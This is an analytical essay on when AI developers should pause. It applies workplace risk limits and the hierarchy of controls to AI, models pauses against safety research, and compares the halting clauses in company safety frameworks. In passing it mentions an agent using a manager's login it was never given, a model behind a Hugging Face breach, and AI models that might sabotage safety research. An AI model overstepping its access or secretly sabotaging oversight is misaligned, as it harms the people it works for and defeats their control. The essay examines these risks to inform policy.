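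HSE sets the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have usually not chosen the risk. It considers a risk below 1 in a million per year broadly acceptable for both groups. HSE also suggests that a single accident that kills 50 or more people should have an estimated frequency of no more than 1 in 5,000 per year. Other industries measure risk differently. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

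In the middle region, an operator has to keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. At that value, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject a £1.5 million measure that could be expected to save one life, but under the *Edwards* test the employer would probably have to pay for it. The law sets no fixed multiplier, but at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station HSE suggested that costs of up to three times the benefit could be reasonable for risks to workers, and about ten times for the higher risks to the public. HSE will also consider banning an activity in this region if its benefits do not justify its risks.

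Applying these limits to AI is difficult because engineers usually calculate risk with probabilistic risk analysis. They list everything that could go wrong, multiply the yearly frequency of each event by its consequences, and add up the results. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, consider this impractical for systems built on language models because nobody can list every possible event and attackers adapt to defenses. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are based on what a model can do rather than how likely anyone is to be hurt.

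*The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* explains that the British framework's three classes can apply whether or not anyone can quantify the risk. HSE's policy is to demand stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially when the harm could be irreversible, and it does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is no risk.

Hendrycks and Mazeika noted in 2022 that some estimates put existential risk from AI over the next century in the single-digit percentages. A 1% risk spread evenly over a hundred years is roughly 1 in 10,000 per year. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk would be at HSE's upper limit for the public, and a 5% estimate would put it at five times that limit. These estimates are personal judgments about a whole field, whereas risk figures for a chemical plant draw on failure records, and an existential catastrophe would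 not necessarily kill everyone. But a developer who believes one of these estimates and continues to build AI needs to explain why a limit that applies to a refinery should not apply to AI.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe another problem with catastrophic risks: if the possible loss is infinite, even a negligible chance of it makes the total risk infinite. They think the ALARP principle eases this problem, because whoever is responsible for the risk can go ahead once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate. That seems inadequate when the loss is infinite, since no finite cost would be disproportionate to it. In practice, the principle needs a limit on how bad the worst case could be, and people disagree about that limit.

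### The ranks applied to AI

The hierarchy was made for workplaces, so applying it to AI involves some choices. The table shows one way to apply it to the refund agent and a frontier model.

| Rank | Refund agent | Frontier model | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Staff pay all refunds | The developer does not train the next model | The decision |
| Substitution | A fixed program pays small refunds by rule | A narrower model, or one trained without hazardous data | The substitute lacks the hazard and brings no worse one |
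| Engineering control | The payment tool rejects anything above $50 | Sandboxes, monitors and filters | The barrier, against both the model and attackers |
| Administrative control | A manager reviews the day's refunds | Rules on who may restart a halted run | Staff follow the rule under pressure |
| Protective equipment | Each shop sets fraud alerts at its bank | Outside organizations strengthen their own defenses | Every possible victim |

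Ziosi and colleagues arrange AI safety measures in a similar order, modeled on Guide 51. They start with the training data, then cover the model and the system around it, and finish with measures that help others protect themselves, such as documentation and incident reports. They rank nothing above data, so they assume that the developer will train something. They discuss halting under deployment, as a step for when the risk is still unacceptable after mitigation. That makes it a last resort, whereas in the workplace hierarchy the employer considers elimination first.

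Feakins and colleagues rank eliminating a hazard first, but doubt that this is always possible for systems as complex as frontier models. They focus on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They object that AI researchers mostly write safety cases about deployment, after the important choices have been made. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. They would like managers at AI companies to weigh the possible harms of a new kind of model before anyone develops it, for example a design that performs better but whose reasoning is hidden from the people monitoring it.

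A measure's place in the sequence is a poor guide to its reliability. Machine unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous abilities from a trained model, resembles inherently safe design because it changes the model itself, but it works more like a removable guard. Ziosi and colleagues find that it suppresses those abilities in most situations, though attackers can often restore them with clever prompts or a little extra training. The same is true of training a model to refuse harmful requests. In one public competition, participants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

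### Substitution as partial non-development

A developer can build a system with fewer capabilities rather than a general-purpose model or nothing at all. This is substitution, and it is also a partial form of not building, because the developer gives up some capabilities. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is useful to biologists and cannot log in with a manager's credentials. Several narrow systems might provide much of what people want from a general one. Narrow systems can still be dangerous. For example, a tool for designing new proteins could in principle help someone design a toxin.

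A developer can also leave hazardous material out of the training data. The evidence on how well this works has changed quickly. Feakins and colleagues write that developers cannot completely design out a model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because there is too much training data to clean. Ziosi and colleagues, however, cite emerging evidence that filtering can robustly keep models from gaining knowledge in complex fields such as science and engineering. They find that it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language.

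*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides some of that evidence. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by frontier standards, on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. The filtered models resisted this retraining far better than models with safeguards added after training, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information provided to them, for instance through a search tool. A filtered model with internet access may therefore still need an engineering control.

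NIOSH's advice to compare a substitute's new risks with the old ones applies here. A model that knows little about viruses is less useful to vaccine developers, who may turn to an unfiltered model with weaker safeguards. Filtering also doesn't prevent harms that come from how a model behaves, such as the refund agent's use of a manager's login or the break-in at Hugging Face. The substitute in those cases would be a model without the training behind that behavior, which would probably be worse at long tasks.

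### How far the analogy holds

The hierarchy ranks controls by how reliably they prevent harm and does not account for what people lose. If hospitals eliminated X-ray machines, radiographers would be safe from them, but doctors would miss many fractures. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear power, where a plant cannot run without some risk of a radioactive spill. HSE counts lost convenience and lost choice as disadvantages of a ban. The top rank therefore does not prove that a halt is the best decision, which also depends on how much risk the halt would remove and what people would lose.

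Under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer on trial for failing to reduce a risk must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. A developer under the same rule would have to show that the drawbacks of waiting, or of training a narrower model, would grossly outweigh the added safety. It couldn't just point to the benefits of AI in general, because many of them might still come after a delay or from the narrower model.

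Eliminating a hazard in one place can also move it somewhere else. HSE gives the example of a ban on one solvent that leads factories to use a more dangerous one. Similarly, an AI company that cancels a model may send its customers to a less careful rival. But engineering controls can do the same. In HSE's other example, an exhaust fan clears the air in a workshop and blows the fumes into the neighborhood. A strict filter on one company's model may likewise drive some users to an open-weight model with no filter. Some hazards do not move, such as the unsafe evaluation that OpenAI ran in July.

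The hardest part of the analogy is that a model's hazardous ability can also be what makes it useful. A print shop doesn't need its solvent to be toxic, but a security team pays for a model's ability to find weaknesses in software, which a criminal can also use. Removing that ability would remove much of the product.

Dobbe offers a partial way around this by locating hazards in the whole system rather than in the model. Following Leveson, he defines a hazard as a state that can lead to a loss under the worst conditions, and that the system should therefore never enter. A refund agent being able to read managers' logins is such a state. The vendor can eliminate it by removing the logins from old tickets, while keeping the model. After a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, Dobbe suggested a similar restriction on use, limiting the car's vision system to situations in which its errors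 could not create a hazard.

Designing dangerous states away works when designers can list them in advance. A frontier model goes into products its developer has never seen, and Dobbe argues that large language models are so flexible that people struggle to set reasonable safety requirements for them. He calls them "unsafe by design" partly for that reason, and suggests that system safety could help people decide when to use AI at all. A developer that cannot say which states its model must avoid cannot design them away, and has to choose between barriers it can only partly test and not building the model.

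## How much risk does a pause remove, and what does it cost?

A developer that decides not to train its next model usually keeps running its current one. During such a pause, the refund agent would still be reading tickets, and every day would give it another chance to find and use a manager's login. This is state hazard, the risk that grows the longer a system of a given capability is in use. Step hazard is the risk that each gain in capability adds, because nobody yet knows how the stronger system will behave. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues.

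### Adding up the hazard

Risk models express both kinds of danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the rates over time gives the cumulative hazard, H, and a standard formula turns H into a probability, P:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

If the hazard is 1% a month for a year, H is 0.12 and P is about 11%. P is slightly lower than H because an irreversible catastrophe can only happen once.

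A pause reduces risk only if it lowers the hazard of moving to the next model by more than the hazard added by waiting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that running the current model has a hazard of 0.2% a month and moving to its successor has a one-time hazard of 5%. A developer that moves now takes a risk of about 4.9%. If it waits six months and learns nothing, the total hazard, H, rises to 0.062 and the risk to about 6%. If safety work during those six months gradually halves both hazards, H falls to about 0.034 and the risk to 3.3%.

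Cancelling the successor avoids its 5% risk. But unless the developer also withdraws the current model, that model's risk of 0.2% a month adds up to the same total after 25 months. Slowing development also adds state hazard, the risk that accumulates over time, because it spreads the same capability gains over more months. It doesn't reduce step hazard, the risk that comes with each advance.

### A ceiling and a deadline

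The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applied this arithmetic to a frontier lab. The lab divides its computing power, or compute, among customers, capability research and safety research. Capability research brings the next model closer, and the lab's own models speed it up. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that scales down the hazard of every later model:

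hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

A regulator in this model wants to promise both a risk ceiling, which the monthly hazard may never exceed, and a development deadline, under which no capability milestone may arrive more than a set number of months late. The deadline represents the country's lead over a rival. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which it doesn't know when it sets the rules.

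Gan took most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), in which a group of forecasters proposes ways for the US government to slow US companies. The example covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. The group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so Gan sets the deadline at 12 months. The ceiling is 4.9% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The AI Futures Project's own example used a ceiling of 1% per company.

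Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. With every chip on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes 17.2 months (from the unrounded figures). The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. The actual minimum is higher, because the calculation leaves out step hazard and puts every chip into safety, which leaves none to build the final model.

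Gan worked out the assumed productivity of safety research backward from a guess. The AI Futures Project estimated that a strict regime of outside risk assessments could cut the chance of takeover from 75% to around 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how fast safety knowledge would have to grow to produce the drop. At the resulting rate, which Gan calls the fitted productivity, each month of safety research at the lab's usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of the remaining later hazard. After 12 months, 36% of the later hazard is left, so cumulative hazard falls from 1.386 to 0.493. Risk during the pause adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 gives a 40% chance of takeover.

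In Gan's model, moving all of a lab's compute into safety research gives researchers 20 times their usual share, but they learn only 2.7 times as fast. This is because Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute, such as when a lab studies the models it already runs, and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

### Learning first, then developing

Gan's main proposal for keeping both promises is a policy called learn-then-replay. For 12 months, the lab stops development and devotes all its compute to safety research, while its total compute grows fourfold. When development resumes, the lab can follow its original path exactly a year late, using an eighth of its compute instead of half and keeping the rest on safety research.

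This policy works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the fitted value. At the fitted productivity, it leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. At 0.69 times that productivity, it leaves an 8% chance. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, Gan has neither found a policy that meets both guarantees nor shown that none exists.

Customers lose 13% of the value of the lab's services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years, since the lab serves nobody until month 30. The later years dominate the total because the lab by then has far more compute and a much better model. A company that depends on revenue to pay for its chips might not last until month 30. If the regulator can be sure that productivity is no lower than the fitted value, it is enough for the lab to spend 7.5 months learning and then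 give 39% of its compute to customers. They then lose about half the value of the services over two years and 4.1% over five, but the risk rises back to 8%.

The ceiling by itself provides much less protection. A lab that stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay is much safer because it keeps the hazard well under the ceiling for most of that time.

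### Pauses with and without safety work

Gan also compares six simpler rules, mostly taken from the AI Futures Project's options. The table shows how much each rule changes the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, compared with 75% at full speed. All the rules use a year of delay except the safety floor, which uses none.

| Rule | What the lab has to do | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | Safety research achieves nothing |
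|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research | −58.6 | −15.3 | +5.4 |
| Pause with safety work | Stop capability research for a year and give its compute to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −4.9 |
| Safety floor | Move compute from customers to safety and keep developing at full speed | −29.1 | −7.4 | 0 |
| Pause without safety work | Give all compute to customers for a year | −12.3 | −6.4 | −3.6 |
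| Risk ceiling | Slow down whenever the hazard reaches the limit | −10.5 | +24.5 | Lab cannot comply |
| Older models only | Do AI research only with models that are a set number of months old | −6.8 | +12.1 | +16.8 |

How the freed compute is used matters more than the pause itself. A year's pause leaves a 20% risk with safety work and about 63% without it. Moving compute from customers to safety research without pausing lowers the risk by more than twice as much as pausing and using the chips only to serve customers.

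A regulator could enforce the weaker kind of pause more easily. The AI Futures Project suggests it as a first step because inspectors need to check only that all of a company's compute is serving outside customers. They would find it much harder to tell safety research from capability research, because most projects probably mix the two. The group proposes requiring companies to publish the results of their safety work and most of its code, so that a company that labeled capability research as safety work would be giving that research to its competitors. If a fifth of the safety compute advances capability anyway, a pause with safety work lowers the risk by 48.7 points, still far more than a pause without safety work.

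The poor result for the risk ceiling is surprising, because the AI Futures Project considers a limit on risk the ideal form of regulation. The group wants most of the slowdown to come late, when the danger is greatest and smarter AIs can help with safety research. In Gan's basic scenario, late research is no more productive than early research. A lab that waits until it reaches the ceiling misses its best chance to learn, and then spends many months with a dangerous model. But when Gan assumes that safety research scales with the compute it gets, the ceiling cuts the risk by 73.7 points, more than any other rule. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether better models and more chips will make safety research more productive.

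### What anyone knows about safety research's productivity

As Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Probably nobody can measure it directly, because such a catastrophe has never happened. Researchers can measure the effect of a particular technique, such as filtering training data or monitoring agents, but they would have to make another guess to convert that effect into a percentage of catastrophic risk per month.

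Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, which aims to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, could greatly reduce the danger. He runs a lab, so his opinion is informed, but he gives no rate that could replace Gan's 8.3%. Holden Karnofsky was much less confident in *We're not ready* (2023), arguing that sufficient protection would need scientific breakthroughs with no predictable timetable, and that even decades might not be enough.

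Automated research could change how much risk a pause removes. Carlsmith considers it a central reason for hope because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but he adds that even automated researchers need enough time at each stage of development. The AI Futures Project worries that a model capable enough to automate AI research may also be capable of sabotaging it, or of training its successor to serve the model's own aims. A lab could then believe it was accumulating safety knowledge when it was not.

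The other inputs are also judgments. The AI Futures Project gave its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Gan cites lower estimates of the danger from forecasters, who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and from surveys of AI researchers, with medians of 5% to 10%. Lowering the starting risk leaves the 0.57 and 0.69 thresholds unchanged only because Gan tightens the ceiling in proportion. With a starting risk of 5%, the ceiling is 0.18% a month. If progress takes 36 months at full speed, customers' five-year loss under the strict version of learn-then-replay rises from 13% to 43%.

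The model also leaves out much of what makes a real pause difficult. It assumes that the lab always follows the rule and that the lab's compute grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does. It also assumes that danger ends once the final model is finished, because a controlled AI of that kind could help make its successors safe. The rival is represented only by a deadline and doesn't react. Gan's paper is also new, and Anthropic's Claude helped derive its algebra and write its code, although Gan checked the output. The exact percentages therefore deserve little confidence. The more robust finding is that a pause achieves little unless researchers use the time to learn something that protects later models.

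### Was 2023 too early?

That finding supports part of Amodei's complaint about the 2023 letter. That year's models were incapable of serious deception or cyberattacks, and studying their alignment risks felt to him like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Supporters of the *FLI open letter* also wanted a pause to give society time to adapt to existing AI systems. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), thezvi expected a six-month pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress. He valued it almost entirely as a precedent, because labs that had stopped once would find it easier to stop together later. Karnofsky would have chosen an immediate worldwide pause, though he was less sure about a partial one. One of his reasons for wanting a pause was that protecting models from theft could take years of information security work. Engineers can do much of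 that work without a powerful model to study, so Amodei's bacteria analogy doesn't apply to it.

Gan's model cannot settle the argument because it starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering, well beyond anything available in 2023. But it shows what Amodei's position depends on. In the basic scenario, a month of delay reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117 at the start and by less later on. After month 15.9, an extra month at the usual rate of safety research does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for the extra research to make safer.

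The prospect of better research conditions is a weak reason by itself to delay a pause. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, the best time for a year's pause is still the beginning. If half of what researchers learn early on no longer applies to the final models, the best start moves to month 2.1, but waiting until then gains almost nothing. Waiting helps much only if both are true. The best start is then month 9.2, and the pause lowers the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for pausing immediately. A case for waiting has to show both that later models will be better to study and that the early lessons would not have lasted. The second claim was plausible for 2023, when models were very different from today's agents. It is harder to believe about 2026, and Amodei himself now wants to slow down.

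Members of the AI Futures Project are confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some think starting today would clearly be good, while others consider it neutral or only slightly positive. They all favor trying a moderate version now, since officials and companies need practice. A government that waits for the perfect moment may also miss it, because its leaders change their minds or because nobody agrees that the moment has come until more dangerous systems exist.

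### The cost of delayed benefits

Most of the harm from a pause falls on people who would have benefited from better AI sooner. Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease is fatal if left untreated. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging.

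His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if medicine could hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

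Bostrom models when to launch AI and finds that waiting is better in many cases. When the initial risk is low, he finds that launching as soon as possible is usually best. As the risk rises, the best delay grows to a few years, though it seldom reaches ten. Both very fast and very slow safety progress shorten the wait, because fast progress soon makes the launch safe enough and slow progress makes waiting pointless. But if the risk is extremely high and safety work achieves nothing, never launching is best in his model. In many cases he favors developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

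About 170,000 people die each day, so if superintelligence would end nearly all deaths on arrival, delaying it by a year would mean roughly 62 million more deaths, or 0.8% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, a one-year pause would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Gan's pause with safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by 55 points, so even a far less effective pause would be worthwhile. If the starting risk were only 1%, though, hardly any pause would be. A pause on new models would also leave today's models in use, so people would lose only the benefits that depend on better ones.

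Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people who already exist. If future generations count too, extinction is a much greater loss, and his earlier work found that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. He had planned to analyze that side as well, but he writes in the online version that he set it aside for length and might never return to it. When a reader objected that people would quote the calculations in support of acceleration, he replied that he would not endorse counting only existing people as the correct perspective, all things considered. Haggstrom, who is 58 and wrote that he would like to reach 65, is one of the existing people whose interests the paper is meant to represent, but in *Full speed ahead* he called its acceleration "abhorrent".

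In "The AI Dilemma" (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who can use AI to make everyone richer, at a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, how long the planner should run the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. People who are already comfortable gain less from a larger income, so they have less reason to risk their lives for it. When AI also helps people live longer, the planner accepts far more risk, because the gain and the possible loss are then both years of life.

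Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) argues that humanity should delay launching AGI as long as safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion each year than other dangers lower the chance of surviving until the launch. Binder was surprised by how easily the model could make it look rational to accept a risk of a few percent. He also found that selfish actors who care about their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks.

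Some economists think that going faster may be safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity is in a dangerous period, advanced enough to create technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period. In "Existential Risk and Growth" (2026), he and Philip Trammell separate the risk that comes with time from the risk that comes with progress, as Gan does. Their argument is most relevant to a long halt at a capability level that is already dangerous, because the risk that comes with time keeps accumulating. It is weaker against an early pause, while models are still weak. In Gan's scenario, waiting 12 months at the start adds less than two percentage points of risk.

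Enforcing a pause carries risks too. Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) argues that even an achievable global pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Carlsmith shares some of this worry, since many forms of international restraint would concentrate power over AI in fewer hands, but he still wants governments to build the ability to stop. He argues that if humanity might need to slow down to survive, refusing to prepare amounts to a plan to die in that case. A pause by one company, or an ordinary national regulation, carries much less risk of tyranny.

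### What happens when the pause ends

An overhang is a stock of unused chips and methods that builds up during a pause and allows faster progress afterward. If an international agreement kept large amounts of compute away from AI development for years and then collapsed, developers could use all of it at once. Because of this risk, the AI Futures Project has proposed a way for countries to destroy each other's compute if an agreement fails, although it sees less need for that in a short national pause. Even under a rule that devoted every chip to customers, human researchers could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile training data.

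Suppose a lab in Gan's model stops for 12 months at the start while its compute keeps growing, then resumes with the same share of compute for capability research as before. It finishes only 5.2 months late. Development after the pause takes about 11 months instead of 18, so society has about 7 months less to react as the most powerful models arrive. Carlsmith is similarly concerned about overhangs because he thinks a sudden release of accumulated progress could harm a civilization that has not adapted to it.

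The faster finish lowers the risk in this model. Even if safety research achieves nothing, the 12-month pause reduces the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, because the lab waits with a weak model and then spends less time with each dangerous one. The benefit disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8, and a pause in month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points. The benefit also assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If moving twice as fast more than doubles the danger per month, as it might when testers can't keep up, the catch-up could make the pause harmful. Gan lists this as a limitation and credits the point to Trammell and Aschenbrenner.

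There is no good historical test, because the labs ignored the 2023 letter and the stops of 2026 covered individual companies for only weeks or a few months. The size of an overhang also depends on whether chip purchases continue during a pause, and Gan assumes they do. Investors might build fewer data centers if companies could not train new models in them. But a lab that may use only a fixed share of its compute for research has a reason to buy more chips, because the same share would then give it more compute for research.

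Regulators can limit a jump in capabilities after a pause by also setting rules for how development restarts. Under learn-then-replay, the lab has four times as much compute when it resumes but may use only an eighth of it for capability research, so development proceeds at the old pace. If a pause specifies only an end date, the lab can put every chip it has gained into catching up once the pause expires.

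## When do developers' own safety rules call for a halt?

A pause can last until a safeguard works, rather than until a set date. Many AI companies have written this kind of pause into their safety policies as an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a stated capability before a stated safeguard is ready, work stops until the safeguard is ready. For example, the refund vendor could commit that if its agent ever uses a login during testing that nobody gave it, the vendor will not release the agent until the payment tool has blocked 1,000 such attempts in a row.

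Under this rule, the developer tries the engineering control first, pauses only if the control is missing or fails its test, and resumes once it passes. The developer therefore doesn't have to choose between pausing and engineering. The rule also gives the engineers' work commercial value, since the product can't ship without it. Its weakness is that the people who decide whether the control has passed usually work for the company that wants to ship the product.

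*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can use two kinds of risk-management indicators to decide when to pause. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures how well a safeguard works, such as how often people trick the model into ignoring its rules. The company sets a threshold for each. Once a model crosses the risk threshold, the safeguard has to meet its own threshold, and if it can't, the company should pause development or deployment until it does.

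These rules don't help if nobody tests the model in time. Anthropic was the only company in the study to schedule its tests both by date and by growth in training compute. Naver, a South Korean company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance had grown sixfold. Most of the others made no real commitment to regular testing, so one of their models could pass a threshold long before anyone noticed.

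### What the companies' texts require

An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found halting conditions in all three of the policies it compared. Twelve companies later published safety frameworks, as they had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul, while six others that had made the same promise did not.

The table compares four frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic has since replaced its text, and OpenAI began revising its own in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

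| Company | Trigger | What stops | What lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | A model crosses a capability threshold and the required safeguards are missing | Training of more capable models; withdrawal of a released model only as a last resort | The required safeguards, which Anthropic might lower if a rival had gone ahead without them |
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement | At High, release; at Critical, further development too | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
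| Google DeepMind | A "Critical Capability Level" | No firm commitment to stop; the company prepares a response plan | Approval of the plan by internal councils |
| Meta | A model would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophe and mitigations fail | Development | Mitigations that bring the risk down to "moderate" levels |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open up entirely new ones. The *Preparedness Framework* itself defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The rule for High models takes effect at release, so it gives OpenAI little reason to stop testing a model that stays inside the company, such as the research model behind the Hugging Face breach.

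OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts, adopted after that breach, also applies before release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking and extended the rule to everything Astra does with tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

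The policies are less clear about who would order a halt. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a post on the forum LessWrong comparing the 2025 policies, lists the bodies involved. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. Google DeepMind sends its response plans to internal safety and compliance councils. Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of its directors. But Stelling and colleagues found that companies often don't make clear who makes the final decision or who has a veto. More than half of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. An outsider cannot tell from most of these documents whether anyone could stop a training run if the chief executive wanted it to continue.

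### Why vague triggers score badly

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it never mentioned, 10% for a bare acknowledgment, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. One researcher proposed each score and two others reviewed it. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

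One criterion is whether a company has a clear policy to put development on hold when it can't meet a control threshold. No company scored above 50%. OpenAI scored 50% for committing to halt development at its Critical level, but lost points for not mentioning the withdrawal of models already in use. Anthropic made a firm commitment on training, but on deployment it promised only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Meta clearly committed to stopping, but the word "uniquely" in its policy excludes any model that adds nothing to what people can already do, however dangerous that is. xAI also scored 50%, although it said only that it "may" shut a system down temporarily if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". The other eight companies scored 25% or less.

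The researchers marked down words like "may" because a framework is supposed to commit a company before a risk appears, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its word. Vague triggers cause the same problem. Several companies set their threshold at "meaningful uplift", which is real help to someone trying to cause harm, but don't define "meaningful". One developer could take it to mean any advantage over a search engine, while another could wait until the model can guide a beginner through making a weapon, and both could claim to have followed the rule. OpenAI was similarly vague in September 2026, when it promised to slow or stop work if going ahead would pose an "unacceptable safety risk".

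OpenAI's trigger for AI self-improvement shows that companies can be more precise. A model is Critical if it helps produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. An auditor with access to the company's records could check this. But the rule would apply only after research had been running at five times its 2024 speed for months. No company set a comparable number for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that at most 1% of attempts to trick the model succeed.

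Companies can reasonably argue that nobody can specify the right threshold for a capability that doesn't exist yet. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be pragmatic. They graded documents, not behavior, and gave credit for having a threshold even if it was too high to catch anything. A careful company with a short policy could therefore score worse than a careless one with a long policy. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42, one of the twelve companies, write its framework.

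Precise triggers are also the most likely to work against a company's interests. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, scored above the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework, published that August, no longer contained those thresholds. The timing doesn't prove that the scores led xAI to remove them. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer loose wording.

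### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

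The change reflects the familiar problem with a unilateral pause, which uses up a company's lead while its rivals carry on. Version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had built a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause.

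Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Stelling and colleagues finished their assessment before version 3 appeared, but their criticism of the older clauses applies even more strongly to the new version. If each company measures its own risk against what its competitors do, all of them can weaken their standards together without any one appearing to add much danger. A condition based on having a lead also removes the pause when competition is closest and the temptation to cut corners is strongest. If two equally matched companies both adopted it, neither would have to stop. Each company also judges whether its own lead is significant, even though it has an interest in not pausing.

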